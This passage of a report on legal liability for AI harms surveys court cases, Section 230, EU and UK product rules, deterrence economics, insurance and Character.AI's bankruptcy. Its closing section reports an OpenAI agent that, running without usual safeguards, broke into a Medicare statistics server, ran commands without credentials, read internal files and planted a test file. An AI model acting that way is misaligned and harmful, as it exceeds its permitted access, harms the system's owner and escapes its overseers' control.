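| *OQ v Land Hessen* | Refused loan | Regulator, over a developer's score | Data protection | Interpretation by the EU's Court of Justice | Returned to the German court |
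| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Death and injury | Developer | Strict product liability | Jury verdict | $243 million; on appeal |
| Herzberg's family and Uber | Death | Both | None tested | No ruling | Settled |
| *Nilsson v. General Motors* | Injury | Both | Negligence | No ruling on liability | Settled |
| Pedestrian and Cruise | Injury | Both | None tested | No ruling | Settled |

### Old doctrines and new analogies

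Every ruling in the table applies law that existed before the dispute. *OQ* comes closest to an exception, because Article 22 of the GDPR is specifically about automated decisions. But the article dates from 2016, and the Court of Justice only had to interpret it.

Results under old doctrine are still hard to predict because a judge has to choose an analogy. Judge Lin could compare Workday to a recruiter or to the maker of a spreadsheet, and Judge Conway could compare Character.AI to a ride-hailing app or to a video game. In each case, one comparison helps the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Appeals courts would normally settle which is right, but *CFHC v. CoreLogic* is the only American case in the table with an appeal decision on liability.

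No court treated an AI system as the responsible party either, which is unsurprising because a chatbot has no money and no plaintiff sought a judgment against one. Aesthetify argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, but this did not help its case. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in a case about the federal hacking statute. Techdirt, a technology news site, explains that under the ruling a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing", and that the difficulty is identifying which person. Courts in the liability cases face much the same difficulty in choosing between a developer, a deployer, a supplier and a user.

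In the United States, but not elsewhere, most plaintiff successes are refusals to dismiss. Starbuck, Garcia, Mobley and Louis all got past a motion to dismiss, but of the American plaintiffs in the table, only those in *Benavides* have won on the evidence. Defendants have done much better once a court or jury looked at the evidence. OpenAI and CoreLogic won, as did Tesla before two California juries in 2023, so plaintiffs have won one of the five cases decided on the evidence. That rate is probably too low because of selective settlement.

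The plaintiffs in Canada and Germany did better but asked for less. Moffatt wanted a partial refund, while the Munich publishers and the consumer association wanted false statements to stop. None of them had to prove a large loss or persuade a jury that a company deserved punishment.

### Fault, disclaimers and the person in between

Much of the difference between the Munich and Georgia rulings comes from the remedy each plaintiff sought. If Walters had sought an order against repetition in Munich, OpenAI's evidence of its efforts to reduce errors would have been irrelevant, and so would his admission that he had lost nothing. He might well have obtained the order, but it would not have awarded him any money.

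The fault requirement doesn't explain every result. Air Canada lost under a negligence rule because it presented no evidence that it had taken care, and CoreLogic won on causation without having to show that its program treated applicants fairly.

When a plaintiff must prove what a company knew, courts also have to decide whether delegating a task to software means the company didn't know. This question came up before Judge Seeborg in *Bouck v. Meta*, the suit over AI advertising tools that Baran and colleagues discussed. Investors alleged that scammers had used Meta's tools to write advertisements for a fraudulent stock scheme. Seeborg thought a glance at the advertisements would have aroused suspicion. Meta replied that its review was automated, so nobody had looked at them. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that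 Seeborg called this answer "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use software for the job.

Goldman finds that reasoning superficial because it doesn't address when a machine "knows" something. The criticism is fair, but Meta's position also has the odd implication that a company could reduce its legal exposure by removing the employees who might notice a problem. Starbuck would benefit if Delaware's courts reasoned as Seeborg did. But Seeborg was ruling on a motion to dismiss a claim of aiding fraud, and actual malice is a much stricter standard.

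Disclaimers have helped mainly when they affected how a particular reader would treat the output. In *Walters*, they supported the finding that Riehl would not have taken the accusation as fact. They help much less against people who never saw them, such as the couple beside the Tahoe. Defamation is unusual because a warning to the reader can defeat the claim of a victim who never saw it, since the tort depends on what a reader would believe. Developers therefore have a reason to make their warnings more prominent, but if a warning stopped everyone from believing the output, there would be little reason to use the product.

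Courts have differed on how liability changes when a person acts between the AI output and the harm. Suppose a court values a loss at $100,000 and assigns 67 percent of the blame to a careless driver or landlord. In Florida, the developer would usually pay $33,000. In a state that makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss, the victim could collect the full $100,000 from the developer. Under the Second Circuit's first-step rule for housing discrimination, the developer might pay nothing. The Court of Justice gave the person's role the least weight, since SCHUFA's score can count as a decision even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

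### Why Section 230 has decided so little

Section 230 is irrelevant to most of the cases in the table. Some arose outside the United States, where it doesn't apply, and others involve a car's driving or a credit score the company produced itself, rather than content posted by someone else. The statute could apply to the American chatbot suits, but no court is known to have decided any of them under it.

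Companies have often chosen not to raise Section 230 as a defence. Character.AI did not raise it in *Garcia*, which an expert quoted by Fortune (2025) took as recognition that the defence is probably invalid for chatbots. Google left it out of its motion in *Starbuck*. OpenAI based its motion to dismiss in *Walters* on its warnings and on the user's knowledge that the answers were false, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). But OpenAI did invoke Section 230 in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, NBC News reports in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Leaving the defence out of an early motion is therefore weak evidence that a company has abandoned it.

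One possible reason for hesitation is that a Section 230 defence is hard to combine with a First Amendment defence. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, considered an algorithm that had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. The court reasoned that if a platform's selection of posts is its own expression, as the Supreme Court had suggested in *Moody*, the selection is not information from somebody else. A chatbot company that calls its output its own protected expression is open to the same argument. Character.AI largely avoided the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive speech.

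The closest rulings concern social media companies that use generative AI, and all come from federal trial judges in Northern California. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts *Ryan v. X* (2024), in which the platform kept its protection even though it used AI to moderate posts, with two cases about AI-enhanced advertisements, *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck*. In those two cases, the judges treated whether Meta had contributed enough to lose protection as a question of fact.

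*Bouck* is the more useful of the two for chatbots. According to the complaint, a scammer could ask Meta's tool for an advertisement promising enormous weekly returns and get several versions with new wording and images. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written them without the scammers' "inspiration", but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he dismissed a similar suit because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. On the allegations in *Bouck*, Meta's protection for distributing scammers' words did not extend to writing new ones.

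Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* suit on 11 June 2026, under a federal statute that bars many state-law claims about false statements in securities sales. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by attributing the false statements to Meta, but that theory made their case one about securities fraud. Another judge dismissed two related suits on the same ground in July. Most chatbot suits don't involve securities, but their plaintiffs face a similar trade-off. Describing a developer more firmly as the author of an answer makes it easier for the developer to claim an author's defences, including the actual malice requirement.

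Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees with plaintiffs that it does not protect chatbots, according to Reason. His opinion doesn't bind judges, who interpret the text Congress enacted in 1996. The best argument for protection is that the developer contributes very little to some outputs. If a user pastes in a libellous paragraph and asks for a spelling check, the user has supplied the libel, and the developer looks much more like a host of someone else's content.

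Lawsuits over the chatbot Grok may present a harder example. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes three Tennessee teenagers who allege that Grok turned photographs of them into sexual images. The user supplies the photograph and the request, but on Seeborg's reasoning the new image would be xAI's creation, because the unlawful part did not exist until xAI's model produced it. No ruling on that point was known by early December. xAI was trying to move a proposed class action over such images from California to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

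Plaintiffs can also avoid the issue by suing over a product's features instead of its words. In April 2026 Massachusetts's highest court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence to the state's claims about Instagram's allegedly addictive design (Crowell & Moring, *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*). National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the defence will fail in the ChatGPT cases for a similar reason. It seems likely to fail against claims about features such as memory or endless conversation, but that is less certain for claims about the content of a particular answer. Congress could settle the matter, but a 2023 bill by Senator Josh Hawley to exclude generative AI from Section 230 did not become law.

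### What Europe's new product rules settle

The EU has changed its law the most. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, although a substantial software update can bring an older product under the new rules.

The directive defines software as a product, and its recitals, which guide interpretation, include AI systems and programs people use over the internet. In Europe, OpenAI would therefore gain little from calling ChatGPT "a software-based service". But the recitals exclude information, which raises the same problem as the mushroom encyclopedia. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A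 reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, and the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

The pharmacy customer with the wrong dose could argue that defective software caused her harm, and the pharmacy could respond that information caused it. The directive's text doesn't settle the point, but her argument seems stronger because the directive covers the program that produced the wrong number, whereas the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake.

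It does much more for someone in Nilsson's position, who needs a company's logs to show why a car moved. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose its relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the car was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the car obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that the car was likely defective or that the defect likely caused his injury. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

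Under the directive, a manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, or reduce that liability by blaming a third party. The victim's own carelessness can still reduce the award. If a European court found the car defective on the facts of *Benavides*, it would hold Tesla liable for all the compensation, and Tesla would have to seek McGee's share from him.

These rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. They do not cover reputational harm, discrimination or purely financial loss, so they would not help Moffatt, the Munich publishers or OQ.

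A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of those harms. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm, which is the hardest thing to prove in the suicide cases. A rejected borrower might have benefited more, because her difficulty is usually finding out how the score was produced. Without the directive, she depends on national fault rules and the GDPR.

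### California and Britain

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Air Canada made that argument in effect, and Aesthetify made it expressly. No court in the table had accepted it, so the law is mostly preventive.

Companies can still use the defences they rely on. OpenAI can dispute causation and foreseeability and ask a jury to assign fault to someone else, and Workday can argue that its customers make the hiring decisions.

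SB 243 took effect on the same date and is more closely connected to *Garcia*. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give clear notice that it is not one. The operator must also have a published protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

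A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. She no longer has to persuade a judge that a careful company would have given the notice. But she still has to show that the violation caused her injury, which would be no easier than under ordinary negligence law. The law also doesn't require an age check, one of the features missing in *Garcia*, so an operator that doesn't know a user's age may avoid the extra duties to minors.

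Britain has dealt with the question Nilsson's settlement left open. Under a 2018 statute, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who need not prove negligence or a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a licensing system with a safety standard based on careful and competent human drivers, but a victim's right to compensation does not depend on whether the car met that standard.

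The 2024 Act also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself. This would not have covered Vasquez, who was supervising a prototype, or McGee, whose Tesla needed a driver. The Act addresses Tesla's marketing more directly by making it an offence to promote a car in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether it can drive itself. It also punishes companies that withhold safety information, as Cruise did. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

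### Bills in Congress and the fight over state law

The most relevant federal proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, lists four grounds on which plaintiffs could sue a developer: negligent design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise, and strict liability for a product that was already dangerous at the time of sale. Juries could infer a defect from some incidents, but plaintiffs would still have to prove proximate cause. Under the bill, Garcia would not have had to argue that an app is a product, but she would still have had to prove what caused her son's death. The bill would displace state law only where the two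 conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from suits over errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use their systems, provided the developers meet conditions that include public disclosures. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from her office, stresses that professionals would keep their duty to check the output. The bill would thus settle how one kind of intermediary, the licensed professional, affects liability, by leaving the patient or client to sue that professional. It would not have helped any defendant in the table, because none of those cases depended on a licensed professional's advice. Both bills were still in committee in mid-2026, and no vote on either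 was known by early December.

Other proposals are further from becoming law. In October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Florida's attorney general wants fines and payments to victims when chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophes, but experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass.

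Attempts to override state law could matter more than any of these bills. President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 and issued an executive order calling for a national AI framework the next month (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). An executive order cannot cancel a state's statutes, so the administration needs Congress. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

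Its sponsors narrowed that provision before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the new bill as a uniform standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, which are different matters from compensation for a false statement or a rejected application. ARI, an advocacy group, objects that state laws would lose force immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to set up. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would also override state AI laws, but Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they had published no text. No federal override of state AI law was known to have passed by early December.

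If Congress passes a law overriding state AI laws, its wording will determine whether it affects lawsuits over AI outputs. The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have spared laws that apply generally, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Negligence and product liability law would probably have survived it, while AB 316 and SB 243, which single out AI, would have been at risk. A clause that overrides state "requirements" could block much more state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this word in a federal statute on medical devices included duties under state tort law, and a patient injured by a burst catheter lost his claims.

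## Whether lawsuits led to safer design

As of early December 2026, no known study had measured whether a lawsuit made any AI product safer. The evidence comes from the timing of product changes and from research on other industries, especially medical devices. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as the default way the United States governs the most capable AI systems. If Congress blocks tort claims against AI companies, injured people will lose a way to get compensation, but it is less clear how much safety everyone else would lose.

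### When a safeguard pays for itself

In the standard economic theory of liability, a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will add a safeguard whenever the safeguard costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose a chatbot causes 12 serious injuries a year, and the developer pays $5 million in damages for each. A better system for detecting users in crisis would cost $6 million a year and prevent four of the injuries. The system would reduce annual damages from $60 million to $40 million, so the developer would save $14 million a year after paying for it.

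If only one victim in ten sues and wins, the developer's expected damages are $6 million without the system and $4 million with it. The system then saves $2 million but still costs $6 million, so a developer that cares only about money will leave it out. The share who sue and win may be even lower for some kinds of harm, since many rejected job applicants never learn that software scored them. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal services, also points out that people who use such a service because they can't afford a lawyer will struggle to sue it when it fails them.

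Punitive damages could make up for the missing claims. If every successful plaintiff received Florida's usual maximum of three times compensation, on top of compensation, the system would save the developer $8 million and would again be worth buying. But juries award punitive damages to punish recklessness, not to make up for victims who never filed claims, and most successful plaintiffs get none.

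The result changes again if the developer is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay what it owes. Suppose all 12 victims sue, but the developer has only $30 million. It would owe $60 million without the system and $40 million with it. Either way it would lose all $30 million, so the system saves it nothing.

This arithmetic leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and lost customers, all of which make safeguards more attractive. It also assumes the developer knows how many injuries a safeguard will prevent, which chatbot developers rarely know.

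Many AI products involve two companies, one that supplies the AI model and another that builds on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which making the supplier liable has two opposing effects. Companies have more reason to invest in safety, but lower profits leave them less to invest. In one version, the supplier passes the cost on through higher access fees, and no company's safety spending changes. Nobody has tested these results on real AI companies.

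### What companies changed, and when

SafeRent's settlement is the clearest case of a lawsuit changing a product, because it required the change. Other changes are harder to attribute to lawsuits, since companies usually faced several kinds of pressure at once.

| Date | Change | Litigation at the time | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Tesla recalls about 2 million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers | Tesla had won two jury trials that year | Federal investigation since 2021 |
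| October to December 2024 | Character.AI adds crisis messages and a separate model for minors | Garcia's suit, then one in Texas | Press coverage; Texas investigation |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | The Raines' suit in August | Federal inquiry; Senate hearing |
| Around 1 November 2025 | Google removes its Gemma model from AI Studio, a public website | Starbuck's suit in October | A senator's complaint |
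| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Garcia's and other families' suits | Federal inquiry; state attorneys general; new California law |
| February 2026 | Tesla stops using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing | $243 million verdict in August 2025 | State ruling that threatened its sales licence |

Garcia's suit probably had the most direct influence on Character.AI's first changes. The company announced new crisis messages within about a day of the filing, almost two months before the Texas attorney general began investigating it. By the time it stopped minors from having open-ended chats, it faced a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and two senators had just introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company attributed that decision to news reports and regulators' questions. But a defendant has good reason not to credit the people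 suing it, and Garcia's suit had produced much of the news coverage.

The ban also addressed one of Garcia's main complaints, that a 14-year-old could use the app. No one is known to have measured whether the ban reduced harm. Some of the excluded teenagers may have moved to other chatbots with weaker protections.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that AI companies respond to harm with minimal or even counterproductive changes. The paper appeared in May, before most of the changes in the table, but its best example is still relevant because it concerns Meta, which the families had not sued. After the suits against Character.AI, Meta loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its own bots.

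OpenAI had started some of its safety work before the Raines sued. In April 2025 it withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o within days of its release because users complained. On 4 August, three weeks before the suit, it announced reminders to take breaks and said it was improving how ChatGPT detects distress. The lawsuit probably had more influence on parental controls, which OpenAI promised on the day the Raines sued and released about a month later. But these controls protect only teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's.

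The most useful measurements also come from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that clinicians had found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. However, OpenAI chose the test, and a newer model might have done better even if nobody had sued. The figures also do not show how many deaths the better answers prevented.

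Tesla's recall owes more to the regulator NHTSA than to the courts. Tesla strengthened its driver monitoring after a federal investigation of more than two years, before it had lost an Autopilot trial. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, this time into whether the recall had worked, partly because cars with the new software were still crashing. A regulator also seems to have influenced the name "Autopilot" more than the courts did. Tesla kept using it in California for months after the *Benavides* verdict and dropped it only when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars there. It is unknown whether drivers now pay more attention.

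Google restricted access to Gemma without changing the model itself. Senator Marsha Blackburn had raised Starbuck's lawsuit at a hearing and then complained that Gemma had invented a rape accusation against her. Within days, Google removed the model from AI Studio, saying it was meant for developers and not for answering consumers' factual questions. Developers could still use it. The removal meant that fewer members of the public would see Gemma's false accusations, but Google did not claim to have reduced how often the model made them.

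None of the chatbot companies had lost a damages trial when it made these changes. The prospect of paying damages may have influenced them, but the lawsuits also had an effect by publicising dangers that regulators and legislators then took up. Deterrence theory, which concerns what companies must pay for the harm they cause, largely ignores that effect.

### Cheaper ways to avoid paying

A developer can also reduce the damages it pays by making lawsuits harder to win. In the example where one victim in ten succeeds, suppose the developer spends $100,000 on new terms of use that halve the number of successful suits. It saves $3 million a year in damages, and the chatbot still injures 12 people.

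A disclaimer can prevent some harm if it makes people check an answer before acting on it. But after *Walters*, a small-print disclaimer may help a developer in court even when most users have stopped noticing it. A developer would need to run an experiment to find out whether a particular warning changes what readers believe, and has little reason to do so if it already has a legal defence.

Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private decision-maker but do nothing to prevent the underlying harm. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 because AI-generated text in its Bing search engine had confused him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who was convicted of conspiring to wage war against the United States. In October 2024, a federal judge in Maryland ordered arbitration under Microsoft's terms of service and paused the case, without deciding whether the text was defamatory.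 Even if Battle wins in arbitration, the result will probably be private and will not bind any court.

Companies can usually enforce such clauses only against their own users, not against third parties such as Naibel Benavides or Suzanne Adams. Providers of AI legal services often go further and limit their liability by contract, according to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*.

The effect of confidential settlements on design is harder to judge. The payments to the families who sued Character.AI and Google may have been large enough to make both companies more careful, but other developers don't know the amounts, so they can't use them to estimate what a missing safeguard is likely to cost.

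Name filters reduce harm, but only for people who complain. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped expose the scandal. Another was Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. The filter protects Hood from a repeat of the false claim, but it also blocks accurate information about him and anyone else called Brian Hood. The model remains just as likely to make false accusations against people whose names aren't filtered.

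### What research on other products suggests

The best-known academic doubts about product liability come from Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. They accept that liability can make products safer, but argue that only the improvement beyond what markets and regulators already achieve should count, since customers avoid dangerous products and agencies set safety standards for cars and medicines. Researchers had studied several widely sold products and found no measurable gain in safety from liability for any of them. For every dollar that reaches a victim, the two sides also spend more than a dollar on average in legal costs.

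Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that this evidence is far too thin to justify abolishing a body of law. Failing to detect a benefit does not show that none exists, and they doubt that any area of law could pass such a test. They also think Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators too much. More basically, they argue that people should be able to hold a company accountable for wrongfully injuring them. On this view, the Raines' suit would be justified even if it never led OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

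Goldberg and Zipursky are right about the burden of proof, but their reply doesn't show that lawsuits make products safer. Polinsky and Shavell's own reasoning supports liability in many of the AI cases. They think liability is more valuable where regulation is weak, and chatbots had almost no safety regulation until 2026. They also think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are not the company's customers, because the company then loses no sales by hurting them. The Benavides, Herzberg and Wolf River Electric cases all involve non-customers.

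Another worry is that liability discourages new products. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared what large US manufacturers paid for liability insurance in the 1980s with what they spent on research. At the average level in their sample, liability costs raised research spending relative to firm size by 15 percent, but at very high levels they reduced it. One explanation is that moderate liability gives companies a reason to design safer products, while extreme liability makes them abandon new products. But the study compares different firms at roughly the same time, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. More research also does not always produce safer products.

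Liability did much more damage when it reached suppliers. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for them. Other suppliers of similar materials became afraid to sell to any implant maker. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. Excluding jaw and breast implants, which were at the centre of the litigation, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. US firms also lost ground to foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. Congress exempted such suppliers from liability in 1998 unless they helped to design or make the implants, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

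Companies that supply models to chatbot start-ups are in a similar position. If a start-up fails, people harmed by its chatbot will look for a richer company to sue, and model suppliers might refuse to sell to companies that serve teenagers or patients. It would be a serious loss if useful products disappeared along with dangerous ones. But DuPont sold a general-purpose material and did not design implants, whereas a model's training strongly influences what a chatbot tells its users. A supplier that can reduce the danger should have some incentive to do so. Judge Conway's requirement in *Garcia* that Google have substantially participated in building the app is close to the line Congress drew in 1998.

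The most relevant evidence on safety comes from *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), which followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of the companies faced a total of 37 mass litigations, with 215,483 individual cases, according to Galasso and Luo's summary. During litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, the defendants became about 40 percent less likely to seek approval for a new product in the category at issue. Competitors selling the same type of device slowed down about half as much. Neither effect spread to other types of device, and the defendants recovered by around the second year after the litigation ended.

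Devices introduced during or after the litigation had fewer reported injuries and deaths, and a smaller share of their reported problems were severe. The researchers did not know how many patients used each device, so the fall in reports could partly reflect fewer users. They also found that sued companies seemed to put more of their inventive effort into safety, a sign of improvement that doesn't depend on how many patients used the devices.

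One likely reason for the slowdown is that plaintiffs may present a redesign as proof that the old version was defective. State rules on such evidence vary, but OpenAI has particular reason to worry because most of the ChatGPT suits are in California, which has allowed it in strict liability cases since 1974. Yet OpenAI released parental controls within about a month of being sued. A software company can change its product for millions of users without making a new device or waiting for approval, and the pressure to act evidently outweighed the legal risk.

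The device study also suggests that secrecy can weaken deterrence. For two decades, the US Food and Drug Administration kept 5.8 million reports of device problems in a database hidden from the public. Galasso and Luo found that publicly available reports made lawsuits more likely, while additional hidden reports did not. Settlements could similarly make lawsuits over chatbots less likely if they prevent other victims and their lawyers from seeing evidence of harm.

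After *Riegel* blocked many state claims in 2008, litigation against the medical devices it covered fell, and the link between litigation and fewer new products disappeared for those devices. Another study, summarised by the Cato Institute, looked at what happened when regulators moved types of device into a less strictly regulated class. Many more companies entered the market, and although some kinds of reported problem became more common, the author concludes that deregulation can improve safety by exposing companies to more lawsuits. Both findings suggest that a federal AI law that blocks tort claims could speed up new products but remove a reason to make them safe, unless its safety rules are strong enough to compensate.

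### What insurers will cover

Insurance could partly solve the judgment-proof problem. In the example of the developer with $30 million, an insurer covering all the claims would expect to pay $60 million a year without the crisis-detection system and $40 million with it. It could therefore offer the developer a discount of up to $20 million for installing a $6 million system. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the system is effective, which is difficult when there are few past claims and the model changes every few months.

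Some insurers have responded by declining to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, a company whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The *Financial Times* had reported two months earlier that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims.

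These exclusions may matter most to deployers such as the pharmacy with the dosage chatbot, because a small business usually relies on its general policy when a customer is hurt. A business that has lost its cover may test the chatbot more carefully or do without it. If it uses the chatbot anyway and can't afford the damages, the victim gets little. Large developers' cover can also fall short. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one source said the figure was lower. The *Benavides* verdict alone would have used up about four-fifths of that amount, and damages from a catastrophe would far exceed it.

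A company that expects to go bankrupt after a large judgment also has little reason to buy insurance, since most of the benefit would go to its victims. Governments can respond by requiring insurance, as they generally do for cars. As of early December 2026, no American state was known to require it for chatbots.

### Character.AI runs out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company described its legal costs as enormous but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

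Character.AI's bankruptcy is poor evidence that liability drives dangerous companies out of business, because computing alone cost the company more than it earned. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's account of the filings. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, and by August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

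Character.AI restricted minors' use of its product while it was losing money every month. This counts against the simplest version of the judgment-proof theory, under which a company this weak financially would have ignored the lawsuits. Character.AI still needed users, investors and app stores, and regulators could have stopped it from operating regardless of how much money it had.

The theory is more accurate about compensation. A bankruptcy filing generally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with injury claims are usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy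 auction* (2026) puts the cash part of that bid at $24.7 million. Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The two bids total about $52 million, less than the $59 million at which the *Benavides* jury valued one family's loss.

The company did not explain in its announcement how it would treat people with injury claims. Families who had already settled may be in a better position, especially if Google paid most of the money, but the terms are confidential. Anyone harmed who has not yet sued now has a stronger reason to pursue Google or the founders, but would face the questions about component suppliers and corporate control that Judge Conway left unresolved.

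The timing of the payments also weakens deterrence. Much of the money from Google's 2024 licensing deal reportedly went to Character.AI's shareholders, two months before Garcia sued and two years before the bankruptcy. So the people who decided how to design the app could have been paid before a court considered whether it was defective. Making only the company liable does little to deter unsafe design by founders who expect to sell their shares before anyone sues.

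It is also uncertain whether the safety changes will last. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the draft contract for bidders included none of the nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia. The company has since said that it will not transfer under-18s' accounts to the buyer, and that the buyer will maintain its safety standards. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026. The families' suits ended without a public order to keep minors out of open-ended chats, so unless the judge or a regulator imposes one, the new owner could let them back in.

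## What the cases imply for advanced AI

In most of the cases so far, an AI system produced an answer or a score, or drove a car, and a large company could afford to pay for the harm. An AI agent, which carries out long tasks on its own using software and the internet, can harm people its developer has never dealt with by taking steps nobody told it to take. More capable systems might also cause more harm than any company could pay for. Courts could probably adapt the existing rules to agents, but suing after a catastrophe would recover only a small part of the loss.

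### An agent in a Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password, read parts of its internal files, and created a small test file there.

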